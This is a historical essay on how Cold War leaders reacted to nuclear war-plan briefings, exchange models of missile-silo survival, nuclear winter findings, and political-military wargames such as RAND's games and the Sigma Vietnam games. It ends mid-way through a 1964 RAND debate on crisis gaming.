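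Eisenhower then asked whether threatening military targets or an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities would better deter the Soviet Union. General Thomas Hickey, who ran the subcommittee's staff, also examined attacks on cities alone. In October 1959 he recommended the mix and called for a 90 per cent chance of achieving the required damage at each target.

That standard requires many bombs. Suppose each bomb has a 70 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its target. One bomb is not enough, so the planner assigns two, which together have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3²). About half the time, both will work and the second will cause more destruction than the standard requires. If each bomb has only a 50 per cent chance, the planner needs four.

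### The SIOP-62 briefings

Hickey's study became a starting point for the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, which combined the nuclear attacks of the Air Force, the Navy and other commands. A new joint staff wrote the plan at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and it adopted the 90 per cent standard and sometimes exceeded it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that the plan had 1,043 aim points, of which 706 were in the Soviet Union. The plan would have produced more radiation than the Joint Chiefs' limits allowed. Its sixteen options differed mainly in how many forces the United States had time to launch.

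In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the nuclear war plan. Kistiakowsky reported that its damage rules produced "overkill". According to the historian David Rosenberg, Eisenhower told his naval aide that the presentation had frightened the devil out of him. Eisenhower approved the plan anyway, a few weeks before he left office.

Eisenhower had known for years that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people. Kistiakowsky told him, more specifically, that his own planners had exceeded the limit he had set two years before. But rejecting the plan would have left the services with separate plans that duplicated each other's targets, and he had almost no time to get a better plan.

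McNamara heard a briefing on the nuclear war plan in Nebraska in February 1961, two weeks after taking office. Fred Kaplan describes him as appalled, partly because the plan called for attacking Albania and other communist countries whether or not they were in the war. That June, the Joint Chiefs estimated that an attack with the full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

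In McNamara's case the plan did change. In March he asked Hickey to study what forces the country would need under different objectives, and he had the guidance for the war plan rewritten. The next plan, SIOP-63, offered more ways to hold back part of the attack, and it shaped American planning until the mid-1970s. The high damage requirements survived in it and its successors. McNamara had years in office ahead of him, authority over the planners, and advisers from RAND who already disliked the old plan and had a different strategy ready. The briefing may have made him more determined, but without that alternative strategy he would have been in much the same position as Eisenhower.

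### Kennedy in 1961 and 1963

Kennedy heard his first net evaluation on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. His schedule lists 44 people at the meeting, and he told them not to disclose even its subject, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The briefers described a Soviet surprise attack in which fallout, at its worst, covered 45 to 71 per cent of American homes.

Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, wrote in his 1990 memoir that Kennedy turned to him after a briefing and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive thinks this may have been the briefing described in a memo by Colonel Howard Burris, the vice-president's military aide. In the memo, published by The American Prospect (1994), Kennedy asks what an attack would do in the winter of 1962 and how long people would have to stay in shelters. The Archive's documents show that the briefing described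 the usual Soviet attack and American retaliation, although the magazine took it for an American plan to strike first.

In a televised speech five days later, Kennedy asked Congress for more money for fallout shelters. He had already announced a larger shelter programme in May, so at most the briefing added urgency.

In September 1961 Kennedy was briefed on SIOP-62 from a text that survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). A week earlier Carl Kaysen had warned in the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that the plan rested on two concepts that "may well be inappropriate" to the Berlin crisis. Kennedy's staff therefore had specific objections to the plan before he was briefed, and McNamara was already having it revised.

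The 1963 evaluation is more likely to have changed Kennedy's mind. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee gamed a war for each year from 1964 to 1968, with the United States striking first in some and the Soviet Union in others. It kept the main assumptions constant, so Kennedy could see whether striking first would help and whether the answer would change over time. The 1962 report had found that the United States would come out ahead, but the 1963 report found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if it struck first.

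On 12 September 1963, Kennedy concluded from this that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The official record was made at the time, and the finding contradicted what the same staff had told him a year earlier. But Bundy had sent Kennedy the main conclusions and some suggested questions in advance, so the record may partly reflect Bundy's thinking. McNamara had also been writing since 1962 that each side could destroy the other.

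His advisers disagreed about what to conclude. General Leon Johnson, who had succeeded Hickey, thought nuclear war was now impossible as long as rational men controlled governments. Rusk replied that if both sides believed this, one of them would be tempted to push the other too far. The war plan kept its option to attack pre-emptively on warning that the Soviets were about to strike.

The yearly evaluations then stopped, and by early 1965 McNamara had persuaded President Johnson to abolish the subcommittee. He argued that other offices did the work better. James Goodby, who helped write its last report, recalled fifty years later that McNamara had been "visibly angry" at its briefing. The report implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder than he had claimed.

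### Nixon and Reagan

In May 1969 Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions about the numbers killed and was obviously worried by how lightly the briefers spoke of millions of deaths. The casualty estimates themselves are unlikely to have surprised him, because he had sat on the National Security Council as Eisenhower's vice-president. Nixon wanted options for smaller nuclear strikes, but he did not sign a directive ordering them until January 1974.

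Reagan had disliked relying on retaliation since before his election. An aide, Martin Anderson, recalled that Reagan was dismayed to learn in 1979, at the warning centre in Colorado, that the country could not stop even one incoming missile. On 1 March 1982 Reagan watched an exercise in which red dots marking Soviet warheads spread across a map of the United States. Thomas Reed, a White House official who was there, wrote in a memoir two decades later that Reagan was stunned.

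That April Reagan said publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but in May he signed a directive to develop the ability "to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008) attributes his public statements to a political backlash against his officials' talk of fighting such a war, so they are weak evidence that the exercise had changed his mind. His diary is better evidence of how the briefings affected him. In November 1983 he called a briefing on the war plan "a most sobering experience". This fits the fear he had expressed before, though it now concerned the specific orders he might have to give.

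### Brezhnev and the button

In 1972, the Soviet General Staff showed Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders the computed results of an American first strike, according to General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the General Staff. The strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of industry and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Danilevich said that Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified". He told this to the American researcher John Hines in a taped interview in 1992, which was published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull.

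The exercise included launches of three real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press a button. Danilevich, who was standing nearby, remembered that Brezhnev's hand trembled and that he repeatedly asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether this was definitely an exercise.

Danilevich was a well-placed eyewitness, but he was speaking twenty years later, after his country had collapsed. In an earlier interview, in 1990, he said that Brezhnev trembled in exercises generally, whenever he had to decide about nuclear weapons. This supports the account of Brezhnev's fear but makes the 1972 scene less certain. It also suggests that he already dreaded the subject before then. Burr and Savranskaya note that the researchers recognised the usual problems of memory in their interviews. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with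 it, but his known doubts concerned the power of Soviet arms makers.

According to Danilevich, the staff never published the summary he wrote, because his superiors thought it would damage morale. In later studies, the staff changed the models to lower the damage, for instance by assuming that more warheads would miss or fail to explode. He also said that planners began to favour striking first, though other Soviet witnesses denied that a first strike was ever doctrine. If his account is right, the exercise frightened Brezhnev and led the staff to make nuclear war look more acceptable.

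Danilevich thought a later briefing had worked better. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro was urging the Soviet Union to take a harder line against the United States, even mentioning nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained how fallout and other ecological effects of an attack on the United States would affect Cuba, and Castro's position changed "considerably". Danilevich is again the only witness cited. But the information may well have been new to Castro, and he had no war plan to defend.

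### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the ground. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of continents fell well below freezing for weeks, even in summer. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warming effect of oceans, and more detailed models soon produced milder results.

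This was a physical model with no strategy in it, but it implied that a country that launched a large attack could ruin its own harvests even if the enemy never fired back.

Reagan had heard about nuclear winter. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that a volcanic eruption had once brought snow in July, and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. But he had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, so he was using the finding to support a view he already held. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the research strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence.

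The evidence for Gorbachev is more direct but later. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. By then he was known above all for ending the Cold War. He also had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including their cost. The Chernobyl disaster may also have influenced him. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), his scientific adviser Evgeny Velikhov said the accident had shown how hard it was to deal with even minimal radioactive contamination. But Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the accident.

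Soviet officers had heard a similar warning long before. Vitalii Tsygichko, who ran a modelling department for the General Staff, told Hines that its analysts had studied climate effects in 1971 and 1972 and predicted serious harm to the whole northern hemisphere. They sent a memo to the defence ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee, which ignored it. Danilevich said that such estimates did influence military thinking in the 1980s, as did the growth of both arsenals, which had made retaliation certain whoever struck first. The main finding was at least a decade old by then, so the circumstances and the people in charge probably contributed more to the change than better science did.

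### Why the plans stayed the same

A leader who is horrified by a war plan may still want to keep it, because its purpose is to frighten the enemy. Eisenhower could believe that people can endure only so much devastation and still want an attack that would paralyse Russia. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that nobody could win a nuclear war, but that forces able to fight a long one would be better at deterring it. Evidence that the war would be even worse does not refute either position.

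The briefers also tended to read the results as a case for more forces, so a president who asked them what to do about the danger would usually hear proposals for new spending. The staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs concluded from the 1956 evaluation that better air defence was urgent. The 1957 report recommended missile defences, more forces on alert and fallout shelters, and later reports repeated much of this.

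Even a president who wanted a different plan had trouble getting one. Burr explains that the target planners worked in Nebraska with little civilian supervision. Carter and Reagan issued guidance calling for limited options and ways to spare cities, but the plans from Nebraska did not reflect it. Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s, and they did not review the plan thoroughly until after the Cold War.

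In Moscow, Tsygichko's department modelled a nuclear war in Europe. The department first assumed that each side would use 20 per cent of its weapons there, then kept lowering the figure to find a level at which Soviet armies could keep moving. Even at 2 per cent, the armies stopped for two days. A related study found that striking every NATO airfield would contaminate Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, and officers confirmed the result after six months of checking.

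In 1973 Tsygichko briefed the chief of the General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, who ordered him to change the conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his job, but the staff classified the findings so highly that few officers saw them. He thought Kulikov believed the results and suppressed them because they undermined the case for military spending and for the doctrine that the Soviet Union could win. This is Tsygichko's own account, and it reflects well on him. He also said that field commanders kept training with maps that showed contamination as neat balloon shapes their armies could drive around.

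## Did exchange models settle disputes or supply both sides?

Soviet generals could keep a calculation they disliked secret, but in Washington in the 1970s, rival camps argued in public over how many of America's 1,054 land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike. By 1978 people on both sides accepted that the number that would survive was falling. They still disagreed about whether this mattered, and it is hard to find a named official who changed sides because of the calculations.

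The dispute ran from about 1974 to 1983. Those who were alarmed spoke of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles in their silos and the United States would not yet have replaced them with anything safer.

### Calculating what survives

RAND's formula for sheltered bombers, 1 − 0.5^*k* with *k* = (*R*/*C*)², also works for silos. *R* is the warhead's destructive radius, which grows with the cube root of its yield and is smaller against harder silos. *C* is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving *C* therefore helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

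For a one-megaton warhead and a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, the lethal radius *R* is roughly 1,080 feet. Each warhead has about a 43 per cent chance of destroying its silo if half the warheads land within 1,200 feet of their targets, and about a 90 per cent chance if half land within 600 feet. These results agree with the odds in the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978).

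Suppose the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and 80 per cent of the warheads work. With the better accuracy, each warhead has a 72 per cent chance of destroying its silo (0.8 × 0.9). A silo's chance of surviving both is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 per cent, so about 80 silos are left.

| Assumption | Survivors if *C* is 600 feet | Survivors if *C* is 1,200 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of warheads work | 80 | 430 |
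| 60% work | 210 | 550 |
| 80% work, but only one can explode at each silo | 140 | 590 |
| 60% work, and only one can explode at each silo | 240 | 640 |

The last two rows allow for fratricide, in which the first explosion destroys the warhead coming in behind it. The second warhead then helps only if the first never arrived.

The number of survivors has gone from 80 to 640 without either side adding a missile, and analysts had reason to doubt every input. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that each country could afford only a limited number of missile tests. The Americans fired theirs across the Pacific, where gravity differs slightly from gravity over the Arctic, the route the missiles would take in a war. Because of the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, nobody could test for fratricide or check how much a silo would withstand. Multiplying the survival chances also assumes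 that warheads miss independently, which would be wrong if an error in the gravity data pushed them all off target in the same direction.

The worry arose in the 1970s because missiles could now carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. An attacker with single-warhead missiles must use at least one for each silo, and since some fail, he uses up more missiles than he destroys. The Soviet SS-18 could carry eight or more warheads. With 264 SS-18s, fewer than a fifth of their land-based missiles, the Soviets could aim two warheads at every American silo.

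### Nitze and Jones

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 arms agreements, did the most to turn this arithmetic into a political argument. In January 1976 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* with two charts by his former assistant, T. K. Jones. Jones compared American and Soviet throw-weight, the payload each side's missiles could carry, and projected a very large Soviet lead within ten years.

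*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out what Nitze feared. The Soviets destroy American missile silos but spare the cities. The president can still attack Soviet cities with submarines and bombers, but the residents have already left or taken shelter, and the Soviets will destroy American cities in return. He gives in. Soviet leaders who expect him to give in can take more risks in every crisis, even if they never fire a missile. The exchange model supports only the first step, the destruction of the silos, while the later steps depend on how leaders would behave.

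Nitze put the case to Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic presidential candidate, on 26 July 1976 in Plains, Georgia. He cited a study in which American forces retaliating in the mid-1980s could kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. McNamara's staff had expected 400 one-megaton warheads to kill 28 per cent. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, objected that Nitze had taken the worst case and made doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. The meeting went badly, and Carter later cited it as a reason for not giving Nitze a job.

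### The critics' numbers

The Congressional Budget Office ran its calculations on SNAPPER, an exchange model that RAND had built for the Air Force. If half the Soviet warheads landed within 1,500 feet of their targets, about 610 American missiles would survive an attack by 264 SS-18s. At 1,200 feet about 470 would survive, and at 600 feet fewer than 100, with a 5 per cent chance that 250 would be left. Nitze also predicted the loss of about 90 per cent. He and the budget analysts differed mainly on timing, since the analysts did not expect such accuracy until the next generation of Soviet missiles, in the mid-to-late 1980s.

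They differed more over what to count. In one simulated war, a surprise attack on all its forces left the United States slightly ahead or far behind, depending on the unit. It would still have about 6,400 warheads, against some 6,000 in the Soviet reserve, but 1,800 equivalent megatons, which indicate the area that weapons can devastate, against 6,000. Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, had noticed the same pattern in the arms debate generally. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* quotes him: "if you are a dove, you argue warheads", while hawks argued throw-weight.

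The budget analysts also estimated that 1,000 of the small warheads on Poseidon submarines could destroy about 75 per cent of Soviet industrial targets. This does not contradict Nitze's 4.5 per cent, because people, unlike factories, can leave a city before an attack.

The paper described three policies, costing from $111 billion to $140 billion up to 2000, but recommended none of them, and its results were compatible with all three. Readers who thought the threat to Soviet cities was enough could choose the cheapest, while those who doubted that a president would carry out that threat could choose a new mobile missile, the MX. As late as September 1981, the Congressional Research Service (1981) listed nine proposals for dealing with the silos, including one to recognise that the missiles were invulnerable.

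### Did anyone change sides?

Nitze had held his view long before Jones drew the charts. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes a paper he gave in 1960, in which he feared that a country preparing to win a nuclear war would gain a decisive advantage over one preparing only to deter it. The United States was well ahead at the time, and no missile yet carried separately aimed warheads. The calculations may have made him think the danger was closer, but his use of them was mostly symbolic, since he already held the position.

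Brown seems to have moved away from Nitze. In 1969 he wrote that the Soviets would be thoroughly deterred if, after an exchange, the military balance was against them and the ratios of surviving population and industry did not favour them. In August 1977 Nitze told him that losing 70 million Americans and 100 million Soviets was a distinctly different outcome from the reverse. Brown told Carter that he disagreed, partly because of "the immense uncertainties in such estimates". Brown's two statements are compatible, since he had never said that such ratios were necessary for deterrence, but if he did change his mind, it was because he had come to trust the calculations less.

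McGeorge Bundy had changed his mind earlier. In 1964 he wrote that the value of American nuclear superiority for peace had "never been small". By 1969 he thought the arms race was politically a stalemate, because any real leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of his cities as a catastrophic blunder. Reaching that conclusion does not require an exchange model. In 1978 he told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that the vulnerability of the silos was "unpleasantly real" but that Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible".

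Henry Kissinger dismissed strategic superiority as meaningless in 1974, but by 1979 he worried that the Soviets were about to achieve it (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). In 1974 he had just come from arms talks in Moscow and had agreements to defend. By 1979 he was out of office and the Soviets had many more modern missiles. His change of role and the growth of the Soviet arsenal each explain the shift at least as well as an exchange calculation does.

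The best evidence of persuasion comes from inside the Carter administration. Brzezinski and his military assistant, William Odom, wrote about "Paul Nitze's scenario" while they worked on options for limited nuclear strikes and on communications that would survive an attack. They were writing privately, so they probably took the problem seriously. Nitze's biography credits the scenario with prompting the work. But Nixon had ordered limited options in January 1974, two years before Nitze's article, so Nitze may only have given officials a clearer example of a problem they already had.

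In 1979 Carter approved the MX and a plan to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The plan resembled a scheme Nitze had proposed in 1976. But Carter needed senators' votes for SALT II, his arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and many of those senators wanted the missile, so his decision is weak evidence of what he believed about the silos.

### The Scowcroft Commission

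Ronald Reagan quoted Nitze in his 1980 campaign, but once in office he cancelled Carter's shelters. He then proposed packing the silos close together so that fratricide would protect them, and Congress refused to pay for it. In January 1983 he handed the problem to a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been President Ford's national security adviser.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted the calculation that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all the American silos with only part of their force. It still recommended putting 100 MX missiles in those silos.

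The commissioners argued that people were wrong to look at the silos "in isolation". If the Soviets timed all their warheads to explode together, the long flight of the missiles aimed at the silos would give American bombers time to take off. If they launched everything at once, missiles from nearby submarines would hit the bomber bases more than fifteen minutes before anything reached the silos. The Soviets could not be confident that a president would hold back his missiles during that interval, after nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil.

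For the longer term, the commission proposed a small missile with one warhead. Two attacking warheads could destroy ten warheads on an MX but only one on the small missile. This part of the advice followed from an exchange calculation, whereas the case for the MX rested more on showing resolve and giving the Soviets a reason to negotiate.

Reagan endorsed the recommendations on 19 April, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That July, Air & Space Forces Magazine described "a sea change in the terms of debate". Several of the people who now supported putting the MX in silos had once worried that missiles in silos were vulnerable. James Woolsey, a member of the commission, had defended Nitze at Plains. James Schlesinger, one of its senior counsellors, had feared that Soviet strategists would one day see the Minuteman missiles as easy targets, according to a history from the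 Office of the Secretary of Defense.

The commission mainly supplied a political compromise. By 1983, the government had run out of acceptable places to put the missile, and the missile's supporters needed an argument for using the silos they already had. No new calculation showed that those silos were safer. The commission's main reassurance was that attacking bombers and silos together would create timing problems, which the Congressional Budget Office had already explained in 1978.

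### Problems without a checkable answer

In March 1980 GAO published a critique of defence modelling that helps to explain why better calculations had not ended the argument. It dealt with models of conventional war, but its central distinction between problems with checkable answers and "squishy" problems also applies to exchange models. Anyone can check that an artillery shell fired at 45 degrees and 412 feet per second lands about a mile away if air resistance is ignored. GAO called the question of what forces NATO needs squishy. Competent analysts can build different plausible models of it and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody can verify any of the models.

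GAO cited a model that ended each battle when one side had lost a set percentage of its troops. A small change in one such percentage could drastically alter the policy conclusion, and the available data on real battles contradicted the rule. The silo calculation was closer to the artillery problem, although nobody could test its inputs under wartime conditions. Predicting whether a president would surrender was a much squishier problem.

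The Pentagon replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory. In a later report, *DOD Simulations*, GAO suggested that a statement about validation might accompany each simulation's results, but it eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. Some modellers were just as critical. Davis and Blumenthal, writing for RAND, warned that many defence models rested on "a base of sand".

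Modellers reasonably reply that officials have to decide anyway, and that using a model at least makes them write down assumptions that others can change. GAO accepted much of this argument. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* argues that even a model contradicted by some of the data has legitimate uses, provided the analyst is clear about what it is for. Brown's 1977 meeting with Nitze supports this. With casualty figures in front of them, they could see that they disagreed about whether a difference of 30 million deaths would change what a government did, and they agreed to run and compare further analyses.

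Exchange models can settle disputes only for people who can see the assumptions. In September 1979, during the fight over SALT II, Nitze wrote to Senator Frank Church that a Soviet attack would destroy about 90 per cent of American land-based missiles, 35 per cent of submarine missiles and half the bombers. He told another senator that two senior officers had found his figures consistent with calculations based on the secret war plans. Members of Congress could not see those plans, so they had to take his word for it.

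A debate over stated assumptions also cannot expose something that both sides have left out. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political scientist Lynn Eden describes a large omission of this kind. For decades American planners counted only blast when they estimated the damage from nuclear weapons, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. Eden traces this to the Second World War, when Air Force officers thought of bombing as knocking down particular buildings with explosives. Their engineers collected data on blast and built their methods around it. They did little research on fire because they thought it depended too much on weather and on what was there to burn, and the lack of research then made fire look unpredictable. By the early 1990s physicists had developed a way to include fire in the estimates, but the government dropped the work.

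Eden argues that the fires from modern weapons would often do far more damage than the blast, and that this damage is predictable. Planners could answer that to be sure of destroying a factory, they should count only the damage they can rely on. That rule is reasonable for choosing how many warheads to aim at the factory, though it leads to more warheads than necessary if Eden is right. But leaving out fire made the surviving American submarines look weaker than they were, so the rule is a poor way to judge whether they could do enough damage to deter an attack.

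## Why were the Vietnam wargames ignored when Proud Prophet is said to have changed policy?

An exchange model can estimate how many missile silos would survive an attack, but not whether a president would then give in. From the 1950s, American analysts and officials also studied such choices by acting them out. The two best-known examples have opposite reputations for influencing policy. In the Sigma games of 1962 to 1967, officials rehearsed the Vietnam War and foresaw much of what went wrong, but the Johnson administration escalated anyway. Proud Prophet, a secret game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war, and people who worked on it say it led the Reagan administration to abandon some of its most dangerous ideas.

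The evidence does not support such a sharp contrast. Two senior officials recorded that the Sigma wargames on Vietnam had weakened their faith in bombing. There is no equally direct public record of Proud Prophet changing an official's mind, and American nuclear doctrine changed little after it.

### How a political-military game runs

*Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel 1977) defines a political game as an exercise in which teams representing governments discuss a crisis set out in a scenario. In American games the home team is usually Blue and its opponent Red. Each team typically sits in its own room, argues about what to do and sends a written move to a control team of umpires. The umpires compare the moves, decide what happens and tell each side only what its government would learn. After several rounds, the players meet to compare what they were thinking,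 and the organisers write a report.

Suppose Blue sends two aircraft carriers towards a disputed coast to show that it wants talks. Red knows only that carriers are coming, so it mines its harbours. The umpires rule that a mine has sunk a freighter. This outcome depends on how Red's players interpret the carriers and what the umpires think a minefield would do, not on any calculation.

Jones (1985), one of RAND's main game designers, conceded in the guide *On Free-Form Gaming* that games cannot reproduce all the staff work of a real crisis, rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end, and are hard to compare rigorously with one another.

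### RAND's two Cold War games

RAND's mathematicians built a game of international politics in 1954. They tried to keep the players' judgement out of it, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought of a player as "something like an analogue computer" that takes in a situation and puts out a decision. The players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, subvert governments or go to war. Helmer hoped the results would predict the consequences of an American strategy.

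The players went to nuclear war several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a fictional Middle Eastern bloc, then occupied both countries.

RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous and made a rival game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each country played its government and could do anything the referees considered reasonable. They submitted their moves in secret, and the referees could leak part of a move, or a false version of it, to the other side. A committee called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. In the last round, three senior diplomats joined RAND's staff and played almost full-time for a month. No government used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds.

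The article attributes this restraint to realism, arguing that the social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions while the mathematicians' players were moving quantities around a board. Realism may be part of the explanation, but the mathematicians' rules also rewarded striking first. In most cases, an attacker that had not yet been hit that year could destroy 50 per cent of its victim's capital and 30 per cent of its population, while one that had already been hit could destroy only 30 and 15 per cent. Only the heaviest kind of attack did the same damage either way. A player who expected war therefore had a good reason to start it, whatever he felt about the victims.

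The social scientists' game did seem to affect players after it ended. W. P. Davison, one of the RAND staff involved, wrote that players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and that they judged real decisions differently afterwards. Davison later ran a version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a graduate student and staunch Democrat expressed new sympathy for John Foster Dulles, the Republican Secretary of State. These are an organiser's anecdotes, and they concern how players felt about their own leaders, which may be easier to change than their beliefs about an enemy.

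Mandel similarly assumed that games could reduce errors in group decision making, but that images of other countries were too deep-seated for a game to do more than reveal them. He concluded from games at RAND, MIT, Yale and the CIA that gaming improved decision making in crises. Players in the Sigma games had a harder task, because they had to reconsider how much punishment North Vietnam would endure.

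### The Sigma games

By 1962 the Pentagon's Joint Staff was running its own political-military games. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that each Sigma game took almost 1,000 man-hours to design and run. The first was small, with two teams of about four people making four moves, according to the archive entry for the *SIGMA I-62 Final Report*. The Red players said they had aimed to win "even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to aim only not to lose. The organisers concluded that American troops sent into such a war would "be there for some time".

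The two games of 1964 had much more senior players, including McGeorge Bundy, General Curtis LeMay and John McNaughton. President Johnson was considering whether to bomb North Vietnam, and wanted to put off the decision until after the November election. In the games, Blue bombed the North to make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South. In one game, General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam and refused to give in. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran that game, recalled that Hanoi sent more troops south, and that the game ended with Blue still bombing while South Vietnam was "worse than ever" (Kempster 1985, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*).

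One of the 1964 games ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam. That figure comes from *Dereliction of Duty*, by the historian and general H. R. McMaster, as quoted on the blog A Horse of Peas (2009). Many of the players were annoyed that the umpires also expected trouble with public opinion, which Pentagon games usually left out.

By the end of 1967 the United States had close to that number of troops in Vietnam. The Hoover Institution (2024), which holds the records of six Sigma games, adds that the games correctly predicted the dates when the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang. Some of the players were helping to make the real plans, so these dates are less impressive than the forecast of Hanoi's response, which none of the players controlled.

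LeMay complained that the umpires had given airpower too little weight. Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh". According to Schneider and Ganz, Robert McNamara thought the games put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage.

The critics were right that the umpires were guessing, because nobody could calculate how much bombing North Vietnam would endure or when American voters would lose patience. In 1964 the game's director wrote that the North could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment", but he was referring to raids by South Vietnamese forces. LeMay could agree with that and still expect an all-out American air campaign to work. The later games, which ran until 1967, kept producing the same result, but this is weak confirmation because the Joint Staff ran all of them, and umpires who knew the earlier results could easily have repeated them.

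### Who believed the Vietnam games

Schneider and Ganz found that George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam despite "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Officials rarely leave such direct evidence that a wargame affected their argument about a pending decision.

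But Ball was already a sceptic before the game, which probably strengthened his view. He had helped to direct the American survey of what bombing had achieved against Germany in the Second World War, and he recalled warning President Kennedy in 1961 that a commitment in Vietnam could grow to 300,000 troops. McCone still supported bombing. In April 1965 he argued that sending ground troops into combat would fail unless the air strikes became much heavier, which was closer to LeMay's position than to Ball's.

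Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson thought President Johnson had "probably" read them, but this is weak evidence because he had only been assured that people at the highest levels had seen his report. The evidence is clearer for Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department. Rostow ordered the larger study that included the game, and Kempster reports that he read the results. The study concluded that escalation would neither intimidate Hanoi nor save the South Vietnamese government. Rostow later became the president's national security adviser and a leading supporter of the war.

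The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider said on a Hoover Institution podcast that McMaster suspects McNamara and others used the games mainly to make the Joint Chiefs of Staff feel consulted. If so, McNamara had little reason to pass on the results. But that would not explain why other kinds of warning also failed. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* says the CIA's analysts repeatedly doubted that more military pressure alone could win the war. RAND researchers interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and told McNaughton that the enemy was highly motivated. He answered that if this was true, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war", but he could not believe it.

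Some officials may have believed the warnings in the Sigma reports and still ordered the bombing because they thought the alternative was worse. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a Communist victory, and he thought policymakers were unwilling to accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to one. The historian Mark Moyar made a similar argument at a Hoover Institution panel in 2024, saying that President Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought it would be far worse if one Asian country after another fell to communism.

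### The 1964 argument at RAND

In the same year, three RAND analysts argued over whether anyone should learn from such games. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) reports that they circulated their drafts through RAND's internal mail, and that one of them, Robert Levine, republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant. Levine had taken part in RAND's crisis games but wanted RAND to stop using them for research.

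*Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints both sides of the argument, and A Horse of Peas quotes the main points. Levine thought that playing through one possible future made it feel more likely than all the futures nobody had played. He called the scenarios "ersatz history" and the players "ersatz people" who differed from the leaders they represented. In his view, a game therefore gave biased ideas about what might happen and no evidence about what would. But he warned that if the organisers worded a result like a policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

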